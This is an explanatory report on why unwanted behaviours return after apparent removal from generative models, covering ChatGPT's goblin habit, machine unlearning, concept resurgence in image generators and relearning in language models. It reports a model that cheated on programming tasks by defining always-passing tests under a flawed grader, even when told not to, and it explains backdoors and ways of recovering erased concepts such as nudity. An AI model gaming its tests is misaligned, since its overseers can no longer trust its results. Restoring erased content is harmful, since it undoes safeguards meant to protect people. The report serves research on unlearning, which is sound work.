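# Why unwanted behaviours return after removal from generative models, and whether repeated targeted correction stops them

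## What does it mean for a removed behaviour to return?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media after training on many examples. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output for a given input. Developers often find that a trained model does something they do not want, such as always drawing nurses as women or cheating on programming tasks. They change the model, test it again and find the behaviour gone. In many cases it later returns, under a prompt that nobody had tried, after further training, or in the next version of the model. Such a return is a recurrence. Because recurrence is so common, "apparent removal" is a safer term than "removal". It means only that the model passed its developers' tests at the time.

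A model gets most of its knowledge from a first, very long round of training on general data. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, on examples chosen to shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these stages can leave the model with an unintended habit. The habit may be a bias, which is a systematic tilt in the output, such as portraying nurses as female. It may also appear only when the input has a certain feature, called its trigger. A trigger can form by accident, when training ties a habit to one kind of prompt. If somebody plants a triggered behaviour on purpose, for instance by training a model to write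 insecure code whenever a particular string of characters comes first, it is called a backdoor.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A harmless case from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates most of the difficulties in defining the return of a removed behaviour. In November 2025, after the release of the model GPT-5.1, users complained that the chatbot had become overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check that followed. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little alarm, but with GPT-5.4 mentions of the creatures rose again, by a larger amount, and this time they were clustered.

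ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, which was set through a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the user's message. The "Nerdy" personality's prompt asked for a playful mentor who punctures pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 for Nerdy and 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 for everything else, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt. If every Nerdy user had switched to another personality and the word had appeared in their responses at the average non-Nerdy rate, total mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their former level and stayed there.

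To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning answers with and without the creature words on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the mentions under Nerdy, but not the other third. OpenAI then tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy condition to the other. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't amount to a controlled test because OpenAI reports no second training run without the reward.

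It seems well established that a habit learned under one system prompt can spread to others, and controlled experiments on smaller models support this. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-4B on answers containing the word "goblin", always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The model then used the word in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, the further the training prompt's internal representation was from the model's default state, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a mean correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that all prompts share a default persona, so training under a prompt close to it alters the shared part and changes the model's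 behaviour under every prompt. These models learned by imitating answers full of the word, whereas ChatGPT's habit began with a reward, so their rates are a poor guide to ChatGPT's.

Transfer was only the start, because the habit also fed itself. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain creature words. Those words then turned up more often in the model's rollouts. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model went on to imitate its own goblins and became still readier to produce them. Once this loop has run, it no longer needs the original reward, since the examples sit in the training data and will teach the habit to any model that trains on them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in them, along with a wider family of raccoons, trolls,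 ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers declined. The company also removed the reward responsible from training and filtered creature words from its data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which also saw the increase when it plotted the words across successive GPT models using its own traffic. Arena noted that it had added no instruction against the words. To a user this looked like the return of a behaviour OpenAI had dealt with, but the corrections had come too late for GPT-5.5.

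Filtering out the words that express a behaviour may not be enough to keep it out of later models. In subliminal learning, a teacher model is instructed to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession, though the data contains no mention of cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) extends this to ordinary prose. When students were trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases, their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points if the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points if it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, even after both keyword rules and a language-model judge had screened the data. However, it also presents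 a method that detects and prevents the transfer.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the risk is lower for a developer who fine-tunes all the weights. The evidence is also strongest where teacher and student are the same model. Results across different models are mixed, and OpenAI's post doesn't say how closely GPT-5.5's starting weights resembled those of the models that wrote its data. Still, filtering out creature words is the kind of filtering that failed to stop the effect in these experiments. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping track of which model wrote which data and testing that model directly for the unwanted trait.

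OpenAI used a quicker fix for GPT-5.5 itself. It added a line to the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Simon Willison (2026) published the wording on 28 April. For users who wanted the creatures back, OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex after deleting every line that mentions goblins from those instructions. Deleting those lines could bring the habit back only because it was still in the model's weights.

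### Removal and suppression

A behaviour is suppressed when it no longer appears but what produces it is still in the weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing the influence of particular training data on a model's weights from suppressing particular content in its outputs, two aims that developers and lawmakers tend to conflate. Developers can suppress content by changing the weights, through further training or direct editing, or by changing the system around the model, with an output filter or a system prompt. Bogen and colleagues call system prompts "generally imprecise".

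The experiments of Zhao and colleagues give an idea of how imprecise instructions are as a way to suppress a behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and with no system prompt it accepted all of them. A system prompt ordering it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none. Instructions were less effective against cheating. In a reinforcement-learning run on programming problems, a flawed grader let the model earn full reward by defining a test that always passed. The trained model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) describes a long conversation about a presentation in early May, in which ChatGPT said "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" and made many similar remarks. This is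 one user's experience, and the ban that OpenAI published was for Codex, so ChatGPT may have been running without it.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it acts as if it had never seen certain data or learned a certain concept. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal statement. It splits the full training data *D* into a forget set *F*, whose influence is to be removed, and a retain set *R*, which is everything else. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average error over *D*. Exact unlearning looks for the weights that minimise the average error over *R*, which in practice means retraining from scratch without *F*. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model's outputs have nearly the same probabilities as those of the retrained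 model.

A model retrained without the unwanted data is the usual reference point because that data cannot have affected its weights. A model that has never read a certain book still gives the book's sentences some probability, so an unlearning method that pushes that probability almost to zero makes the model differ from a retrained one in a new way. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this overshoot. It compared several methods at equal levels of forgetting, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each method's output probabilities and those of the retrained model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Methods that steered the model back towards its state before it had learned the forget set had divergences of roughly 2 to 4. Methods that pushed down the probability of the forgotten text had divergences of roughly 5 to 7, even after a search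 over 32 settings, and made the text far less probable than it was for a model that had never seen it. A test that checked only whether the model still produced the text would have rated the two groups alike.

Evidence from inside the model also casts doubt on tests of outputs. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate unlearning methods leave the supposedly deleted information recoverable from a network's intermediate layers, even when its outputs suggest success. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explains one reason clean deletion can be hard, using a small model that reports which attributes are present in an input. When two attributes share internal structure, a linear edit that removes one also removes the other. Training the model not to report one of them avoids that damage but may leave the attribute recoverable.

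Retraining a large model without the unwanted data is usually too expensive, and Bogen and colleagues show that even a perfect retraining would not guarantee that the unwanted outputs disappear. A model trained without a certain telephone number may still produce it, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data showed Mickey Mouse only in people's personal photographs, can still draw Mickey Mouse on request. The forget set, meaning the data to be removed, is also partly arbitrary. Someone who wants a model without Spiderman has to decide whether pictures of children in Spiderman costumes count, and a set wide enough to be safe would include comic books, spiders and much else.

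The goblins are an even worse case, because it is hard to say what the forget set would be. Fantasy novels are full of goblins and a good model should be able to discuss them, so the aim was never to eliminate the word. The cause was a reward for playful creature metaphors. A model retrained on data without goblins, but with the same reward, could well have produced metaphors about some other creature instead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They propose two separate counts: the share of responses that contain the expression, and the share in which a human judge finds it out of place. Only the second count can show that a tic has gone. Wu and colleagues reviewed the models available on 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest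 ones, so it is hard to tell from published figures how the GPT-6 models compare with GPT-5.5 in this respect.

### Four ways back

A behaviour that seems to have gone can return by four routes:

- A new input draws it out. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user tells a model some public facts about a person whose records it never saw, and the model infers that person's state of health from what it learned about similar people.
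- Later training restores it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data wore away a chatbot's safety training.
- It survives under a trigger that nobody tested. In one of their own experiments, a model used the word "goblin" in 4.5% of its answers under most prompts and in 61.0% under the prompt it had trained with.
- A source left in the training pipeline puts it back, as the fine-tuning data did with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

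These kinds of return need different remedies. When the input supplies what was missing, the behaviour can return even if the change to the weights worked. Bogen and colleagues adopt the name "ununlearning" for this. It can happen even in a retrained model, so any defence has to check the prompt or the output. Recovery through later training suggests that the removal left something in the weights for the new training to build on. Researchers have studied this kind of return most closely, calling it concept resurgence in image generators and relearning in language models. They can measure it with the relapse share, the fraction of the improvement that later training undoes. A behaviour can also re-enter through the pipeline, so a developer could remove it completely from one model and still find it in the next.

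Testers miss a trigger mostly because they don't search widely enough, and the example in the list shows how easily this happens. Zhao and colleagues got the 4.5% figure by adding a penalty during training to keep the model close to its original behaviour when no system prompt was present. Without the penalty, the figure under other prompts was 39.4%. Anyone who tested only those other prompts would have reported that the unwanted behaviour was almost gone, when it had become slightly more frequent under its own prompt, up from 56.0%. Zhao and colleagues confined the behaviour to that prompt deliberately, but a developer who corrects a model only on the prompts that come to mind could produce the same pattern without knowing it.

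GPT-5.5 would also have passed a casual test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour spent with the GPT series without getting a mention of goblins in basic single-turn chats. At the time, Arena could plot such mentions in its own traffic, and OpenAI's staff were seeing them in Codex.

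## How do erased concepts return in image generators?

ChatGPT's goblins are hard to study from outside because only OpenAI can retrain the models involved. Image generators are easier to experiment on. Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models, delete a concept from a copy, train the copy further and count how often the concept returns. Researchers call the deletion step concept erasure, a form of unlearning. The concept may be a celebrity's face, a painter's style, a kind of object or a broad category such as nudity. People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, so what happens after erasure matters in practice.

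### How a prompt steers the image, and what erasure changes

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps, often 50. During training, the developers mix a compressed image *z*₀ with random noise *ε* to get *z*ₜ = √*α*ₜ *z*₀ + √(1 − *α*ₜ) *ε*, and the network learns to predict *ε* from the mixture, the step number and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and at each step removes some of the noise it predicts.

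The prompt influences the picture through the network's cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and two matrices in each cross-attention layer convert the embedding into a "key" and a "value". Each region of the unfinished picture takes in mostly the values of the words whose keys match it best. To strengthen the prompt's influence, the software usually runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs by computing *ε*(∅) + *w*[*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅)], with *w* greater than 1.

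ESD, a well-known erasure method, reverses this formula. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *GEM* that ESD fine-tunes the network so that its prediction for the unwanted prompt becomes *ε*(∅) − *γ*[*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅)], where a frozen copy of the original model supplies the *ε* terms. The edited model treats "Van Gogh" much like an empty prompt, with an added push away from Van Gogh, and *γ* sets the strength of that push.

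Unified concept editing (UCE) uses a closed-form edit, which calculates the new weights directly from a formula instead of training them gradually. The new key and value matrices give a celebrity's name the keys and values that "a celebrity" used to produce, while a list of other words keep their old ones. Mass concept erasure (MACE) combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning.

### Concept resurgence

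Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning a model on harmless pictures can bring back a concept that had been erased from it, an effect they named concept resurgence. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 covers seven erasure methods. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, they tested SDD and EraseDiff, which have similar aims to ESD, and SalUn and SHS, which identify and retrain the weights most important to the concept.

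They set each method four tasks: erase 100 celebrities; erase Iron Man; erase automobiles, ships and birds; and erase depictions of hate, self-harm, violence and harassment. Then they fine-tuned the erased model on other material of the same kind. After the celebrity erasure, for example, they used 25 generated pictures of each of ten other celebrities, including Jimmy Carter and Kristen Stewart. They trained for 1,000 steps, using LoRA for every method except UCE, for which they trained all the weights. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the table gives the share of images in which an automatic classifier found the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

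| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | (model unusable) |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
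| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The celebrity figures are the clearest. The classifier recognises more than 99% of the celebrities that the original model draws. Measured from a starting level of 0.99, fine-tuning undid roughly 95% of ESD's reduction in recognisable celebrities, 70% of EraseDiff's, 37% of MACE's and 0.3% of UCE's. A good score straight after erasure did not predict how well the erasure would last. EraseDiff had removed every recognisable celebrity, a better result than UCE's, but then lost most of that gain.

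The other columns need more careful reading. The Iron Man test used only five prompts, and for several methods the uncertainty is almost as large as the rise. SalUn had barely erased the objects, so little could return. The objects MACE erased did not return. Suriyakumar and colleagues report three methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the celebrity results were much the same. ESD went from 0.291 to 0.929 and UCE from 0.002 to 0.004. ESD's Iron Man result, however, stayed at zero.

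Resurgence doesn't take much training. In a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities, the classifier found them in 12% of pictures after 20 training steps on 250 images, and in 16% after the full 1,000 steps on only 50 images.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether erasing more concepts at once makes them more likely to return, using up to 100 celebrities or five objects. Resurgence rose sharply with the number of erased concepts for ESD but showed no such pattern for the other six methods. They left Iron Man out of this comparison because erasing more than one fictional character badly damaged every model. Erasing concepts one after another is a different procedure with its own problems.

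### Does the new data have to resemble what was erased?

Pictures of ten celebrities are harmless, but they are related to pictures of 100 other celebrities because both sets contain faces and the prompts have the same form. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) independently reported in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts return even when the fine-tuning prompts are general or unrelated. The most recent test suggests that the return is usually smaller with such prompts.

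In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then used three common personalisation techniques to teach the model to draw one particular dog from four photographs in 200 steps, as an ordinary user might. With DreamBooth, the technique that restored guns most after erasure with ESD, the success rate of prompts for a gun rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after ESD and from 0.08 to 0.10 after UCE. Both the training and the erased concept differ from those in the celebrity experiment, so the difference in recovery can't be attributed to the dog alone. The results do show that light personalisation doesn't normally lead to near-total recovery.

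These low figures come from plain prompts, though. Li and colleagues also used an attack that searches for wordings likely to bring the concept out. After LoRA training on the dog, the ESD model produced a gun from plain prompts at a rate of only 0.06, but the attack's success rate had risen from 0.20 to 0.60. Testing the personalised model with only plain prompts would therefore have missed most of the damage.

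### Why UCE held, and what that proves

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's erasures last because its edit is direct. It maps the name itself to a more general concept, such as "a person". MACE's closed-form step instead works on the words around the name, and its additional fine-tuning may make its erasures easier to undo with later fine-tuning.

UCE's erasure still held when the researchers fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, where UCE makes its edit. Recognition stayed at 0.004 or below whether they had erased 5, 10 or 100 celebrities, so the erasure didn't last simply because later training missed the edited weights. The location of the edit alone can't explain the result either, since ESD changed mainly the same layers in these experiments and the celebrities it erased came back almost completely. The form of the edit is therefore the most likely cause, but the study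 didn't test that directly. Its theoretical analysis covers a simplified linear model and doesn't establish why UCE and ESD differ.

UCE also works on fewer kinds of concept than the celebrity figures suggest. Its unsafe-content rate hardly changed during fine-tuning, but it was already 0.649 beforehand. The test used prompts whose images a classifier had judged inappropriate at least 70% of the time, so UCE had removed very little. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a similar failure with golf balls, which a classifier still detected in 80% of images after UCE's edit. They suspect the settings were the cause. UCE did better on Van Gogh's style, and they class that erasure as robust because recognition never crossed their 30% threshold for revival, though it rose from 11% to a peak of 24% as they trained the model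 on ten successive sets of pictures. UCE seems to work best when a concept depends on a specific name.

Even after UCE, the concept survives in the weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, examined ten kinds of object and three art styles. After UCE, ordinary prompts produced a recognisable example in 4.4% of images. Textual inversion raised the rate to 71.2%. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for an embedding, in effect an invented word, that makes the model draw the concept. Lu and colleagues call this kind of erasure "avoidance". It is a form of suppression, though a very durable one in UCE's case.

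They contrast avoidance with removal, in which the model loses the ability itself. Of the methods they tested, the closest to removal was gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. Ordinary prompts and textual inversion each recovered the concept in only 0.6% of images. However, accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE, so part of this resistance may reflect a model that is worse at generating images in general.

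### When the erased concept appears unasked

Suriyakumar and colleagues also saw erased objects appear when the prompt asked for something else, which they call incidental concept resurgence. They used MACE to erase cats, trucks, automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Given the prompt "a photo of an airplane", the edited model drew a partial airplane with a wing on the ground. After they fine-tuned it on unrelated objects, the same prompt produced an automobile.

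Incidental resurgence, in which an erased object appears when the prompt names a different one, is rare. Across 2,000 prompts for objects that the model was supposed to keep, the highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 images, for SDD with five objects erased. MACE's rate was 0.30% with three objects erased and 0.40% with five, while UCE's was 0.37% with three and 0.03% with five. ESD's rate was close to zero. EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn had no cases, although their erased objects came back in more than 90% of images when a prompt named them. Incidental resurgence is therefore evidently not just a stronger form of the resurgence that occurs when a prompt names the erased object.

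The count covers images that showed an erased object after fine-tuning but not before. It doesn't include the rate for the original Stable Diffusion, which may also occasionally put a car in an airport scene, so some of these cases could be ordinary mistakes. Even a small true rate would be awkward for a developer, because a filter that blocks prompts containing "automobile" wouldn't catch a prompt that mentions only an airplane. The developer would have to check the generated images instead.

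### Restoring a concept from a few images

Someone who wants the concept back can train on it directly. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) use this to test how deeply an erasure method has worked. Their procedure, MemoRa, starts with an erased model and a few pictures of the missing concept. It runs the diffusion process backwards to find noisy versions of those pictures, blends pairs of them to make more training examples, and trains a small LoRA adapter on the result. This takes about 15 minutes.

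Polowczyk and colleagues counted nudity detections for erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a percentage of those for the original model. Their recovery method, MemoRa, raised this figure from 20.42% to 68.31% for ESD, from 21.83% to 36.62% for UCE and from 9.15% to 24.65% for MACE. It stayed at zero for SHS. They also report a "Knowledge Recovery Score", which is the same as the relapse share. For ESD, this score was 60% on nudity and 81% on parachutes.

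They distinguish short-term forgetting, which a few pictures reverse, from long-term forgetting, which resists them. Their figures show that a method's resistance can vary by concept. SalUn had a recovery score of only 8% for nudity but 85% for parachutes. Resistance can also be a sign that the model has lost much more than the concept. On a standard measure of the distance between a model's pictures and real photographs, where lower is better, the original model scored 17, compared with 129 after SHS had erased nudity and 233 after EraseDiff had. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts that still bring the concept out, is more promising. Its pictures stayed close to normal, at 19, and MemoRa recovered 18% of the lost nudity and 4% of the parachutes.

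Any model can learn from new examples, so recovery alone doesn't show that the old knowledge was still there. Polowczyk and colleagues therefore restored nudity by training on pictures of men only, then tested the model on women. In 100 pictures from the ESD model, detections of exposed female breasts rose from 39 to 158, the same count as for the original model. The training pictures can't have supplied the details of female anatomy, so the weights must have held much of that information already. The experiment can't show how much came from a surviving concept of nudity and how much from general knowledge of bodies. Separating the two would require repeating the training on a model never trained on nude images.

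### Reaching erased images without retraining

Changing the noise from which the picture starts can also bring back an erased concept, without any change to the weights. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues took images of an erased concept and ran the diffusion process in reverse, through the model it had been erased from, to find a starting noise for each image. When they ran the same model forwards from that noise, it redrew the image with good accuracy. This worked for all nine erasure methods and all six concepts they tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

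Sufficiently strange starting noise might make a model draw anything, so they also checked whether the noise they had found was plausible. They measured how far its likelihood was from that of ordinary random noise, and divided this by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the erased images are no harder to reach than everyday photographs, and successful erasure should push it far higher. The highest ratio they found was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many were close to those of the unedited model. They also found at least ten widely separated starting points for each image in a sample, so blocking one would achieve little.

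This is weaker evidence about the weights than it first appears, because much of the picture's detail may sit in the starting noise. That noise consists of 16,384 numbers, which the search sets using the target picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them and put the result through the same process. The model partly reproduced even this shuffled picture, though much less accurately and from less likely noise. A user would also be unlikely to find such a starting point by chance, because randomly drawn noise usually produced no sign of the erased concept.

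A test by Lu and colleagues separates the methods better. They ran the first 5 of 50 steps with the original model, then had the erased model finish the picture. A classifier recognised the concept in 42.7% of pictures from UCE and 1.1% of those from gradient ascent, compared with 78% when the original model ran all 50 steps. The early steps reveal part of the concept here too, but both erased models had the same head start, so the difference between them must come from their weights. This agrees with the textual inversion results that a model edited with UCE can still draw the concept, even though the original prompt no longer produces it.

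### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX

Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which are now old. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the older network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and learn the direction from noise to image instead of predicting the noise. According to *GEM*, most erasure methods target the older design, and the few adapted to the newer one either erase unreliably or remove too much.

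The change matters most for UCE because it edits the network's cross-attention layers, and FLUX has no separate layers of this kind, according to *EraseAnything++* (2026). FLUX also relies on a text encoder built to interpret whole sentences, which makes it harder to tie a concept to one word. Older methods transferred to FLUX tend to leave part of the concept behind. UCE can be adapted to run on FLUX, but its durability on Stable Diffusion is no reason to expect durability on FLUX.

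Erased concepts also seem to return in newer models. Polowczyk and colleagues applied ESD to FLUX.1 [dev] and found that nudity remained at 53.85% of its original level before any attempt to restore it. MemoRa raised it to 94.24%, a relapse share of about 88%, compared with 60% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This result covers one erasure method and one concept, which was restored using pictures of the concept itself. The evidence on harmless fine-tuning is still limited to older models. Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, so their results don't show how likely fine-tuning FLUX on a few photographs of a dog is to bring an erased concept back.

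## How do language models regain what they unlearned?

Language models can also regain what they unlearned through further training. As with restored images, it is hard to tell whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it anew from the new data.

### The unlearn-then-relearn experiment

To test for recovery, researchers start with a model that can answer a set of target questions. They put the material behind those questions into a forget set, apply an unlearning method and confirm that the model can no longer answer them. They then fine-tune the model on other data and ask the questions again. This data can be part of the forget set, text on a related subject, or unrelated text. Recovery from part of the forget set matters mainly when someone wants the knowledge back, while recovery from unrelated text would affect anyone who fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose.

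Many of these experiments use gradient ascent, which can ruin the whole model if unconstrained. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that makes smaller updates as the text being unlearned becomes less likely. Researchers often combine either method with training on a retain set to protect the model's other abilities.

In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.8% to 38.9%. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Within 25 steps of fine-tuning on held-out samples of the target material, accuracy rose to 61.0%, regaining 85% of what had been lost. The model may have recovered the unlearned knowledge or learned some biology from the samples.

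Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, deal with this by requiring that the new data be insufficient to answer the target questions. They point out that an earlier test had used the first three Harry Potter books for relearning, although some of its questions, such as who Harry's friends are, could be answered from those books. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. They gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

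recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts the models had learned during pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88%. Even perfect removal wouldn't bring the rate to zero, because guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 65%, for example, guessing would produce a recovery rate of 38%.

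A stricter comparison uses a model that never had the knowledge. If both models receive the same fine-tuning and the unlearned one ends up with more of that knowledge, the difference must come from something left in its weights. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much smaller models that store facts as links between entities. Large language models are usually too expensive to retrain for this comparison.

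Fine-tuning may also repair general damage done by unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a collapsed model whose score rose for this reason, so researchers need to test unrelated abilities as well. If the training answers contain the removed information, fine-tuning teaches it again. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, studied a model that had unlearned the identities of three celebrities in photographs. They retrained it on the model's answers from before unlearning, which can contain the missing names.

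### Recovery from small, loosely related data

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They took Phi-1.5, a small model that knew these authors, and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of them. For each author, they chose one book as the target, set aside every pair that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on a sample of the remaining pairs.

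In one test, the model had to continue a list of famous books by the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, starting with *Promise by the Seine*. The original model answered *Le Petit Sultan*, and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on pairs that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, the model again answered *Le Petit Sultan*, which was not in the new data. In a similar experiment on Llama-2-7b, researchers restored the name Hermione Granger using Harry Potter excerpts, after removing every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger".

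In both experiments, the missing words returned in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover. More relearning didn't always improve recovery, and on TOFU the success rate fell when relearning went beyond about 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues also tried relearning from public information. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found online articles on their subjects and had GPT write general background paragraphs from them, making sure that none directly answered a test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model scored the replies. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.20. With NPO, the score fell to 1.00 and then rose to 5.08. In both cases, relearning restored 83% of the lost score.

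These scores measure how relevant a reply is to the question, which is a looser standard than correctness. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model wrote garbled text, so part of the improvement may just be the text becoming readable again. The book titles are stronger evidence because the model had to produce the exact words.

### Topic or sentence form?

Hu and colleagues' relearning data shared a topic with the forgotten text and, in the TOFU experiment, a question-and-answer format. The shared topic seems the natural explanation for the relearning, but the format may also have contributed. In BLUR, a later benchmark that sorts relearning data by closeness of topic, closer data restored more of what the model had unlearned.

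Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that this comparison was unfair. BLUR trained once through each dataset, so the larger datasets gave the model more updates. Recovery could also peak partway through training and then decline, so the result depended on when BLUR measured it. Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best score reached during training. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. However, they scored recovery by how much the wording overlapped with the original model's answers, and this overlap can rise when ordinary phrasing returns without the facts.

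Their main experiment separates topic from form more cleanly. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to unlearn ten TOFU authors and used questions asking for an author's full name as the target. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained full-name questions about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

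similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*,

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and *L* is the length of the longer one. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the set on the same authors and 0.45 for the set with the same form.

The set with the same form restored more names after all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the missing names, even with long relearning, although they contained those names. The full-name questions about other authors restored the names after only a few updates.

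To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its stock phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the phrasing became improbable faster than the name did. Full-name questions about other authors make the phrasing likely again, and the model then produces the name, which unlearning had suppressed less.

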